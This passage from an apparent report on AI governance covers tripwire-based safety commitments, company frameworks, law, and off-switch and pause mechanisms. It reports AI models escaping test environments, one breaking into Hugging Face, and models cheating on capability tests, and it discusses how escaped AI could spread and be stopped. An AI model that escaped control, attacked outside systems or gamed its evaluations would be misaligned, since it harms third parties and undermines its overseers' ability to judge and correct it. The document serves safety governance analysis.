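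*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes separate thresholds for automation and rapid improvement, based on a workshop with 20 participants. A laboratory reaches the automation threshold when losing its AI agents would set its research back more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. AI reaches the rapid-improvement threshold, which is potentially much higher, when it could improve itself or other systems enough within about a year to cause tens of millions of deaths or disrupt key government institutions. It would have to make these improvements with help from only a handful of people and less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training.

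These thresholds fit the same four-part form as the weapons example:

| Part | Advice on weapons | Automation of AI research | Rapid improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripwire | A novice with the model has a substantial chance of making a weapon | Losing the AI agents would hurt more than losing half the staff | AI could reach catastrophic abilities within about a year, with few people and limited computing |
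| Early test | Questions that normally need an expert | Research tasks that take people weeks, amount of AI-written code, staff reports | Capability rising faster than its earlier trend |
| Protection | Safeguards that resist jailbreaks, and secure weights | Staff who understand how the company trains and tests its models, and tools that catch agents misusing computing power | Rapid disclosure to the government, and security against both spies and AI systems |
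| If not ready | Do not deploy or store the model | Limit agents to work that people can check | Stop agents from doing research on more capable models |

The last two entries in the bottom row are only suggestions. Clymer and colleagues describe their thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action", so they don't specify what a company must do if it reaches one unprepared. This is a serious gap. A company can keep a model that gives advice on weapons away from the public by not releasing it, but a model that automates research can start a takeoff without leaving the company. The promise therefore has to restrict what the company does with its own models.

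The comparison with laying off staff is less precise than it sounds because the result depends on what limits the laboratory's output. If losing half the staff would halve output, AI agents reach the threshold when they double it. If computing power is a tighter limit than staff, and losing half the staff would cut output by only 30 percent, the agents reach the threshold when they raise output by about 43 percent. In 2026, researchers in the surveys that METR collected put their own gains from AI at two to four times. Some companies may therefore have crossed the threshold already, although people often overestimate how much AI helps them.

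Clymer and colleagues think most of the necessary safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so an if-then commitment has to include preparation that starts immediately.

### Where to set the tripwire

A tripwire needs a margin for the time between tests as well as for the lead time of the response. Suppose again that danger begins when AI can complete a research project of 160 hours, and that the length of task it can complete doubles every four months. The protection takes six months to build, each round of testing takes a month, and the company tests every three months. At worst, a model passes the tripwire just after a test, and the protection is ready ten months later. Task length doubles two and a half times in ten months, so the tripwire should be at about 28 hours.

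If the company tests every six months instead, the tripwire has to come down to 17 hours, or to about 8 hours if the tests might also be missing half of what the model can do. These numbers assume a constant doubling time, which would not hold in a fast takeoff.

Anthropic's first policy required the company to test its models every three months. It also set a margin, aiming for tests that would give warning while a dangerous model still required six times as much effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. Anthropic admits that one round of tests finished three days late. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months, saying the shorter one had encouraged rushed work, and dropped the sixfold margin because nobody could yet calculate the right size.

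Those were reasonable complaints, but they show how a safety margin can shrink. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that rate, a sixfold margin would last almost ten months. If progress became twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year and the margin would last less than five months, so a model could use it up between tests six months apart. Anthropic's policy at the time reduced this risk by also calling for tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, which would happen in under four months at the faster pace. Unlike a fixed schedule, a rule like this makes tests more frequent as progress speeds up.

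The lowest tripwire gives the most warning, but it also produces the most false alarms. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that people will act on a company's first alarm, and that each false alarm reduces this chance by a third. With some invented detection rates, the choice might look like this:

| Tripwire | Dangers caught in time | False alarms before the real one | Chance that people act on the real one | Chance of a timely response |
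|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 2 | 40% | 38% |
| Middle | 80% | 1 | 60% | 48% |
| High | 40% | 0 | 90% | 36% |

The middle tripwire performs best, but if false alarms did not reduce trust, the low one would be best by a wide margin, with an 86 percent chance of a timely response. The best way to get that benefit is to make the early response so mild that nobody minds if it was unnecessary. A model that completes 8-hour research tasks might trigger more frequent testing, one that completes 17-hour tasks might trigger work on the protections, and only one that completes 60-hour tasks would trigger a pause. Anthropic did something similar in 2024 when it turned a tripwire for AI that could copy itself and survive without help into a "checkpoint", which would prompt further tests and faster preparation instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards.

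### Forecasts and the burden of proof

A company can gain time by acting when it forecasts a capability instead of waiting to observe it. In 2023, OpenAI promised to strengthen its security if a model reached a High level of risk or was on course to reach it. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that in November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for accelerated research because of what it expected from future models.

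Forecasts are also easier to skew than observations. If a model can already complete 40-hour tasks and task length doubles every four months, AI will reach 160-hour tasks in eight months. A company that needs a year to build protections for that level should already have started. But a company that would rather not start can predict a slowdown, and nobody can prove it wrong until it is too late. To prevent this, the commitment could specify the forecasting method as well as the tripwire. For example, it could require the company to extend the trend of the past six months unless an outside evaluator agrees that the trend has broken.

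Another way to gain time is to act when tests can no longer rule out the danger. From October 2024, Anthropic had to make the case that each model was far enough from its thresholds. In May 2025 it turned on stronger protections against weapons misuse because it could no longer make that case well enough. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post explaining the policy's 2026 rewrite, that more than nine months later the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

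Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reports that in August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and paused some of the work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that by September 1 the company had run more tests and decided that Astra did meet that level. The model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Waiting for proof would have delayed the pause by more than three weeks.

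This approach raises more false alarms, and it gives a lot of power to whoever decides what counts as ruling a danger out. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision about a risk assessment, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to represent the public interest. If the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers are taking similar risks, the board and the trust must both approve it.

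A chief executive who decides whether a tripwire has been reached must also answer for the revenue lost if it has. Outside evaluators have less at stake and may reach a different conclusion. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by July, months before the company announced that they had.

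### From the first policies to the current ones

Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023. It modelled its AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and promised to pause training and deployment if its models became more dangerous than its protections could handle. OpenAI followed in December with a policy that rated four areas of risk from Low to Critical. It would deploy a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was Medium or lower, and continue developing one only if that risk was High or lower. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework described dangerous levels of capability and possible responses, but did not match the responses to the levels.

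By mid-2024, sixteen companies had promised to publish similar frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. No regulator enforced these promises, and Karnofsky warned that voluntary commitments would probably not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities.

The companies have since revised their frameworks several times. On automated AI research, the main rules are:

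| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | July 2026 | April 2025, with a rewrite announced in August 2026 | September 2025 |
| Tripwire | AI could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or probably accounts for a doubling in the pace of progress | High: AI helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. Critical: AI research is fully automated, or progress is five times as fast as in 2024 for several months | AI makes progress substantially faster than in the past, or could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |
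| Protection | Research on extreme security, logs of all important AI development, checks on models' behaviour, outside review | Strong security at High. The company had not yet specified what Critical would need | Security that rises with capability, and a written safety case before large-scale internal use |
| If not ready | The company promises to delay only under certain competitive conditions | It stops development at Critical until it has specified protections | Managers decide whether the safety case is good enough |

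All three companies recognise that automated research could be dangerous, but they would act at different points. An assistant as useful as a mid-career engineer could arrive long before a model that replaces everyone. OpenAI's Critical level has the clearest instruction to stop, but by the time progress has been five times as fast for several months, a takeoff would be well under way. OpenAI partly addresses this with a leading indicator, an AI agent that is better at research than human scientists.

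### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause alone

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in February 2026, made the largest change so far. The company had previously promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. It now separates what it plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plans include a public Frontier Safety Roadmap and regular risk reports. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by GovAI, points out that the roadmap's goals are not hard commitments, although Anthropic accepts that missing them would "reflect poorly" on the company.

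Anthropic explains the change as a collective action problem. If one careful company pauses while the others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite, gives further reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. People generally understood the old policy to require protecting future models from the most capable government hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of building such models within two years, but Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the security ready by then without pausing, possibly for years.

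Karnofsky also thinks the promise made it harder to judge risk honestly. Staff knew that declaring a threshold crossed could do enormous damage to the company, and Karnofsky felt great pressure to conclude that the models were not yet capable enough to cross it. Karnofsky does not believe anyone gave in to this pressure, but wanted to remove it. A pause also might not have alarmed the public. There may be a long "grey zone" in which a company can't show its models are safe and nobody can show they are dangerous, and a company that paused then might seem to be raising a false alarm.

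In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, including when competitors were not following similar rules, but he accepts that the company was responsible for giving the impression of a firmer commitment. Both points seem right. Someone who took a job at Anthropic because it had promised to pause would have good reason to feel misled, even if the new policy is better.

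The company could have protected the finding from pressure without removing its consequences, by keeping the promise to pause and letting an independent evaluator decide when the threshold had been crossed. This would have eased the pressure on staff, but it would not have solved the problem of competitors.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has, or is about to have, a model that meets its threshold for automated research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if one rival is three months behind and has weak security, because Anthropic then lacks a clear lead and not all its competitors are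 careful, yet this is when a race would be most dangerous. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it has not promised to.

There is a case for the rewrite's achievable goals. Karnofsky believes the old policy made Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak for help with weapons, because staff in many departments knew the company had publicly promised this. The promise of near-perfect security had no such effect, because nobody knew how to keep it. The roadmap consists of goals that staff think they can reach. In February 2026, Anthropic gave itself until January 2027 to become as good at finding jailbreaks as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal in October. This is encouraging, but the goal didn't require the company to give up a product or stop a training run.

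### What the law makes binding

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company uses thresholds to recognise capabilities that could cause a catastrophe. The company chooses the thresholds itself, and can change them if it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore does little to stop a company from openly withdrawing a commitment, though it makes it harder to secretly ignore one.

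The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. A company that follows the code must define levels of risk, estimate when its models will reach the next one, leave a safety margin, and go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. This comes closer to a legal if-then commitment than SB 53 does, although the company still sets the levels.

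The penalties differ greatly. Suppose a company with annual revenue of $50 billion would lose $6 billion by pausing for three months. The largest fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which would hardly affect the decision. The EU can fine a company up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide revenue, which would be $1.5 billion here. That is still less than the cost of the pause, but a board would have to take it seriously.

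The White House accord of September 2026 sets controls but no tripwires. It does not specify a capability level at which a company must do more or stop.

### Moving the threshold

Critics often say that companies choose vague thresholds and move them when a model gets close, and there is some evidence for this. In May 2025, the month Anthropic activated its stronger protections, it narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic admitted that it was becoming difficult to rule out its lower threshold for automated research, and two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. It revised the threshold again in April and July.

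OpenAI took even less time. On August 18, eleven days after saying that Astra might have reached the Critical level, it announced that it was rewriting the framework that defined that level. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company considered the framework, which mostly dated from 2023, unsuitable for its newer systems.

The companies reply that they learn what a threshold should measure only when models get near it. Anthropic defended excluding insiders by arguing that misuse of its models for weapons was more likely to come from a jailbreak available to many users than from theft by a few employees. In July, it changed the wording on automated research because the old version could have counted a model as dangerous even if overall progress was slowing. These arguments are sensible, but they would be more convincing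 if Anthropic had made them before its models were close to the thresholds.

OpenAI's tripwire also helped lead the company to pause about two weeks of training, put its largest run on hold, and require new monitoring that adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety. The tripwire was not the only reason, since another unreleased model had recently broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. But a company with no threshold would have found it easier to treat Astra as an ordinary release.

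### Keeping a promise when it becomes expensive

A promise to stop is easiest to make when nobody expects to need it. Suppose a company promises to pause for three months if its model can automate most AI research, and the model reaches that point three years later. By then the model may be worth billions of dollars, competitors may be close behind, and the staff who would have to stop work may sincerely believe that the company's success is good for the world. They could honestly persuade themselves that the tripwire no longer makes sense.

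Karnofsky's experience at Anthropic seems to support this objection. The promise began to distort the company's judgement as the threshold approached, and the company withdrew it rather than keep it. Karnofsky expects that no voluntary policy will make a leading company pause for long on its own, and he thinks it is better to admit this early than to abandon the policy at the last moment. If he is right, planners should treat a company's unconditional promise to pause unilaterally as weak evidence of what it will do.

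Competitors make the problem worse. Karnofsky thinks some companies would see a rival's pause as an opportunity, so he does not consider the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would prefer that everyone stopped. METR's original proposal allowed for competition with an escape clause. A company could continue if others' progress made the risk unacceptable and it had tried everything else, but it had to admit that it was no longer acting safely. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar clause for when another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

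The obvious solution is to hold every developer to the same rules. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for shared national and international standards. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company later proposed that every developer should have to show that its safeguards work before passing a series of limits, beginning with a check on how well people can monitor a model. It did not say where the limits should be. Until governments adopt such rules, a promise is probably easier to believe if it depends on competitors' behaviour.

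### Alarms that have already sounded

Some people think AI has already crossed the tripwires of a few years ago, and want companies to honour what they call retroactive if-then commitments. This means asking what a careful person would have promised in 2020 and acting on that promise now. Such a person might well have promised to stop if an AI escaped from its test environment and attacked another company, or if one cheated on tests of its own abilities, both of which had happened by August 2026.

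A tripwire set in advance is a useful check because people get used to each new capability and then compare the next model with the last one instead of with their original fears. A company that raises its threshold slightly every year may never pause development, even though each change looks reasonable.

But old tripwires can also be wrong. Anthropic's first policy treated an AI's basic ability to copy itself and survive without help as a reason for much stronger safeguards. A year later, the company decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not require those safeguards. Karnofsky had warned that many early tests and protections could look ill-conceived after another year or two.

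A company can deal with both problems by keeping its old tripwires in writing and retiring one only when it can explain what it has learned since setting it. Anthropic gave such an explanation in 2024. A company has a much weaker case for retiring a tripwire if its only reason is that models have passed it and nothing terrible has happened yet.

### Making a promise harder to drop

Publicity is the simplest device. Anthropic publishes a list of every change to its policy, shares its complete risk reports with at least 200 employees, and lets staff report violations anonymously. It also promises not to use contracts to stop former employees from raising safety concerns. These measures make it hard to break a rule quietly, but they did not stop the company from replacing the policy.

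A waiting period would help more with that. If changes took effect only after 90 days and never applied to a model already in training, a company could still correct a bad tripwire but could not change it to exempt its latest model. The policy could also make stopping the default. At present, someone usually has to persuade a chief executive to pause. Instead, work could stop automatically when an outside evaluator reported that a model had reached the tripwire, and restart only if the board agreed and signed a public explanation. This could be expensive if the evaluator was wrong, so the automatic stop should be short.

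A company could also back its commitment with money, for example by giving a trustee $1 billion to donate to a safety charity if the company ignored its own tripwire. The trustee would need a clear test, because lawyers could argue for years about whether progress had been "dramatic". Laws are the strongest device because they can impose larger penalties and also bind competitors, but legislators work slowly and may choose the wrong threshold.

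Combining several of these, a developer might promise the following, with invented numbers:

- An outside evaluator tests every new model before the company uses it widely in its own research, and again whenever effective compute has doubled.
- If a model completes 17-hour research tasks at least half the time, the company starts building the next level of security within a week.
- If a model completes 60-hour tasks at least half the time and the security is not ready, AI agents stop working on more capable models for 30 days.
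- The board can end the stop early or extend it, but has to publish its reasons and the evaluator's opinion.
- Any change to these rules takes effect after 90 days, and does not apply to models already in training.

A board could still break this promise, but it would have to do so publicly and against an evaluator's advice, and it couldn't redefine the tripwire first.

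## Keeping slowing, pausing and shutdown possible

A developer that promises to stop its AI agents for 30 days needs to know where they are running so that its engineers can stop them. It also needs to be able to pay its bills for the month while less work gets done.

A government also has to be able to carry out its plan. In the worked example, strict limits always took effect when the government ordered them. If they take effect only with probability *r*, the hedge's expected loss with the good signal is 40 − 9.9*r*. The slow bet's loss is 37, so the hedge is better only if *r* is more than about 30 percent.

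### Stopping one AI system

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) consider it fairly straightforward to shut down an AI that runs only in data centres (*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, 2025). But stopping an AI in the middle of a task can itself cause damage. If someone stops an agent halfway through moving a bank's customer records to a new database, some customers may be in both databases and others in neither. Engineers can prevent this by making the agent work in small steps that it can finish or undo. They should also log every program it starts and every password it uses, so that they can shut those off too.

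Stopping an AI that has spread to personal computers is much harder, so a company that wants to be able to stop its agents has to do so before they get out. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing an escaped AI through internet addresses, and requiring cloud companies, online financial services and job sites to check that their customers are people, so that it cannot rent more computing power. They say a government might, as a last resort, cut off part of the electricity grid or disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, but they don't know whether this would work. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

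Withdrawing a model from customers is easier if the developer runs it on its own computers. In *'All Together Now' in AI*, Parekh (2026) writes that in June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, and then restricted OpenAI's too.

Customers then have to manage without the model. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims a day, of which AI handles 900 and people handle 100. If it loses the AI for twenty days, it builds up a backlog of 18,000 claims. Even if the AI comes back able to handle 20 percent more claims a day than before, clearing the backlog takes another 100 days. The insurer can reduce the damage by keeping an older model ready, or by having people handle all the claims for one day every few months to find out what goes wrong.

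### Stopping one company

In the United States, a company that slows down alone seems to face little antitrust risk, but companies that slow down together face more. On September 12, 2026, Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued the companies, alleging an illegal agreement to give customers slower progress than competition would have produced (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down by itself.

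Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least allow them. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. In November, contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating whether existing law allows this kind of cooperation. So a company that would pause only if its competitors did can't be sure that it would be legal to arrange a joint pause with them.

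A company also needs enough money to survive a pause. Suppose it earns $5 billion a month, spends $6 billion and has $12 billion in the bank, so its money would last a year. Of its monthly spending, $4 billion is for computing power it must pay for even if it doesn't use it. If it stops training and some customers leave for a rival with a better model, revenue might fall to $4 billion a month, and the money would run out in six months. If its contracts let it resell enough unused computing power to recover $1 billion a month, the money would again last a year. The company should negotiate resale rights before it needs to pause, because by then the supplier will know it has no choice.

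During a pause in training, a company can use its chips to serve customers or to test the safety of the models it already has. OpenAI's brief pause in August 2026 showed that a leading company can stop a training run, but not that it could afford to stop for a year.

### An off switch for many countries

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) uses the term "off switch" for the technical, legal and institutional means by which governments could halt dangerous AI work around the world. Barnett and Scher think a halt will eventually be necessary and might have to last for decades, but that people who disagree should still want a halt to be possible.

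MIRI's *Summary* of its work, published in April 2026, describes how governments might use the switch. An AI disaster could persuade them to agree to a short pause, which would give them time to set up a longer moratorium. They could also pause before any disaster, since there may not be one small enough to serve as a warning. In either case, narrower AI, such as systems for medical research, could continue.

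The off switch relies mainly on controlling AI chips, since the most advanced models need thousands of them and only a few dozen highly advanced factories make them. Barnett and colleagues list 35 measures that could help and grade how ready the technology was in mid-2025. They saw no technical obstacle to 15 of the measures, thought 12 needed significant work, and found that 8 did not even have a working prototype:

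| Task | No technical obstacle | Needs significant work | No working prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the chips | Track shipments, inspect and monitor data centres | Gather chips in registered data centres | Chips that report their own location |
| Control production | Watch for new factories, verify that a factory has shut down | Restrict equipment and materials, inspect factories | Checks that new chips contain the required controls |
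| Control how people use the chips | Set computing limits, install controls such as kill switches in data centres | Define dangerous capabilities, choose which data centres to monitor, make chips that run models but can't train them efficiently | Controls inside the chips, reliable monitoring software, limits on home computers |
| Monitor developers | Required reports, outside tests, whistleblowers, espionage | Safety inspections, auditors inside companies | Auditing by AI |
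| Keep dangerous models from spreading | Limit access to models and the release of weights | Protect weights and research secrets from thieves | Models that run only on certain chips or that nobody can retrain |
| Limit research | Keep track of important researchers, instruct models not to help | Define the banned research, monitor researchers' work | |

A measure can be technically ready without any government using it. In 2026 the EU has a threshold for training compute and some reporting rules, and Anthropic has promised outside evaluators access like that of its employees. But MIRI's *Summary* still describes governments as mostly leaving AI development to the companies, and no treaty lets inspectors count chips in both the United States and China. Barnett and colleagues want international tracking to begin soon because chips will become harder to find as they spread.

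The measures governments need also depend on when they act. If they wait until a dangerous model exists, they have to control how people run and modify it as well as what they train. If they act earlier, they might only have to stop the production of new advanced chips. Countries could verify a halt fairly easily with satellite images and electricity readings, because the factories are large and expensive. Barnett and colleagues think such a moratorium could delay dangerous AI by decades, but only if it begins before the world has built enough chips to create such AI.

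### The draft international agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, have drafted the kind of treaty that would put MIRI's off switch to use. It would work like this:

1. The United States and China form a coalition, lead its executive council, and persuade other countries to join.
2. The coalition bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. It approves and monitors those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaves smaller ones alone.
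3. Members find the chips that already exist, using company reports, sales records, electricity data, inspections and intelligence services.
4. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, has to keep them in a monitored facility.
5. Inspectors track new chips from the factory and check whether the chips in these facilities are running existing models or training new ones.
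6. Members ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement impossible to verify.
7. The coalition restricts chip exports to countries outside the agreement. It can answer violations with sanctions, and then with stronger steps to disrupt the project.

The ban starts at a tenth of the computing power at which the EU presumes systemic risk. It would have covered DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

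The chip limit is so low because it is meant to ensure that a group with unmonitored chips would need a long time to train a banned model. If an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. But Scher and colleagues note that, on past trends, better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. To give the same protection, the limit would have to fall from 16 chips to about 5 after one year, and to a single chip after two and a half.

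This is their main reason for restricting research. They worry even more about a sudden discovery than about steady progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of computing at once. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. Governments would interview these researchers, protect whistleblowers, and check that approved training runs use only known methods.

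Scher and colleagues believe their proposed agreement would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it when it was written, but they say the political will does not exist. A US pause without China might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused but did nothing about the rest of the world, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

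By the autumn of 2026, interest in a US-China agreement to slow AI had grown. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites a poll in which 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), AI topped the agenda for a coming meeting between the American and Chinese presidents. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that a pact could work without trust if it included shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and wants the United States to threaten trade restrictions to win a mutual deal.

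### The compute pause button

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of rules and devices that would also work by controlling chips. Hardware controls might stop a chip from working unless its owner renewed a licence, or let it connect at high speed only to a fixed group of other chips, so that nobody could quietly assemble a larger cluster. A registry would record who owns each chip, and sellers would have to check their customers' identities. Governments would control exports and could limit how many chips factories make.

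Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the system to income tax. A legislature decides what people owe, employers withhold some of it from wages, and auditors look for cheating afterwards. Similarly, governments would set a limit on computing, hardware would block most attempts to exceed it, and inspectors would look for the rest. People can easily ignore a limit that isn't enforced, and enforcement without inspections gives them a reason to cheat in secret.

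They mention possible limits of 10²⁵ operations for a training run and 10²⁰ operations a second for a cluster. A cluster that fast could reach the training limit in about 28 hours. Monthly inspections would be far too infrequent to prevent this, so the limit has to work automatically or somebody has to monitor the cluster continuously.

Better algorithms would eventually make any fixed limit on computing power too high. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose giving all new models the same broad set of tests, and lowering the limit when a new model matches an earlier one's performance with less computing power. This is more practical than relying on an expert panel to guess correctly, but developers would have an incentive to hide their most efficient models from the testers.

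Export controls exist, and companies already know how to check a customer's identity. But Al Ramiah and colleagues say that several of the pause button's mechanisms, especially the hardware ones, are not ready to use. They also don't assume that governments want to build the system or that institutions could run it.

### How the option wears away

A government could lose the ability to pause without deciding to give it up, for example because people may come to depend on AI services. This dependence matters more for a shutdown than for a pause in training, because hospitals and banks can keep using an old model while nobody trains a new one. But Scher and colleagues point out that if a model can already automate AI research or cause a catastrophe, governments have to control how people run it as well as training. The later they act, the more of the economy they might have to disrupt.

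Companies can also lose the ability to pause by promising to spend more. If the company in the earlier example signed a contract for another $1 billion a month of computing power, its $12 billion would last six months instead of a year, even if it didn't pause or lose any customers. Lenders and suppliers would also have more to lose from a pause, and would probably lobby against one.

Released weights are even harder to deal with, because even a treaty can't recover every copy. Barnett and colleagues mention models that run only on particular hardware, which would make stolen or leaked weights less useful, but this idea has no working prototype.

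Progress in algorithms may be the hardest of these problems to solve. In an essay for the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes independently of it, uses an estimate that the computing power needed for a given ability halves every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A pause might slow this progress by leaving researchers less computing power for experiments, but AI that automates research could speed it up. If the halving time fell to two months, the project with a tenth of the computing power would need less than seven months.

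### What it costs to hold the option

Some of these preparations take only money and effort. A register of chips does not stop anyone from using them, and a rehearsed shutdown interrupts a company for a few hours. But inspectors could leak trade secrets, and a ban on publishing the weights of powerful models would prevent many legitimate researchers from studying them.

A long halt would need much more surveillance. Barnett and colleagues' list includes tracking where important AI researchers are and monitoring their computers. Carlsmith expects checking what researchers are working on to be much harder than finding data centres. To be highly confident that nobody anywhere was secretly improving algorithms, a country would need a surveillance system that Carlsmith considers frightening in itself.

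International control of AI could also concentrate power. Within one country, a regulator doesn't need to own any models to decide whether a company may build one, much as an aviation authority approves aircraft without making them. Carlsmith doubts that this would work between rivals. To judge whether an American model was safe, an international body might need to see its algorithms, and the United States would worry that an inspector would pass them to China. If all the countries shared their algorithms, the secrets would be more likely to reach illegal projects. If one country took charge, it could become dangerously powerful. And if nobody could approve new models, the pause would have no good way to end.

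Scher and colleagues reply that racing to build superintelligence could concentrate power even more, perhaps in the hands of ten people or fewer. They also point out that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict the publication of nuclear research. These are good reasons to compare a halt with what would otherwise happen, but governments might still keep their new powers once the danger was over. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of a bad permanent order as medium even in their preferred scenario. Carlsmith suggests expiry dates and several independent overseers, which would help if the most powerful members respected them.

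### When to use it

People who take the dangers of AI seriously disagree about whether to pause. MIRI wants to build the off switch and then halt, while Carlsmith wants governments to be able to pause if stronger evidence shows it is necessary. Others favour a conditional pause, which begins only if a model reaches a stated level of danger. Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, argues against pausing at all.

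| Position | Best argument | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Build the switch, then halt | Nobody can reliably predict which model will be dangerous, so governments should stop before anyone trains it | A halt lasting decades might need extreme surveillance and could still fail |
| Keep the option and use it on stronger evidence | A few extra years for safety research could prevent a catastrophe, and they would be worth the delay | The evidence might come too late |
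| Pause only on stated conditions | Researchers can study more powerful models first, and people can support the plan without agreeing on the risk | Tests can miss a danger, and developers can train models to pass them |
| Do not pause | A pause could slow safety research and end in a sudden jump in ability | Governments could limit chip production too, and lift the pause in stages |

Carlsmith weighs how much a delay would reduce the risk from AI against the deaths and other risks that would continue during it. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 percent. Suppose a safe superintelligence would eliminate both. Delaying it by another year is then worthwhile if that reduces the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations get.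 If safety research reduces the risk by 3 points in the first year of a pause but only 0.05 points in the tenth, the pause should end before the tenth. By the same reasoning, it would be a mistake to continue a pause until somebody could prove that AI was completely safe. Carlsmith thinks the comparison favours a pause of at least a few years, while Nick Bostrom reaches a shorter limit by considering only people alive today.

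Carlsmith also questions the common belief that every country would race whatever the others did. Suppose a country expects a 50 percent chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if both slow down. If the rival races, the country has good reason to race too. If the rival slows down, racing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and winning may not be worth that. Each side could therefore prefer to slow down as long as it believed the other would. This depends on both governments taking the danger seriously, since one that thought the risk of extinction was 1 percent would have much less reason to stop.

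Scher and colleagues would not wait for AI to reach a stated danger level before pausing development. They say no one can reliably predict when AI will develop dangerous capabilities, and that controls become more invasive once a dangerous model exists. A conditional pause can allow for these problems by setting a low tripwire, but a very low one would start the pause almost immediately. The two proposals would then differ mainly in who has to provide the evidence and what would allow development to resume.

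### How a pause could backfire

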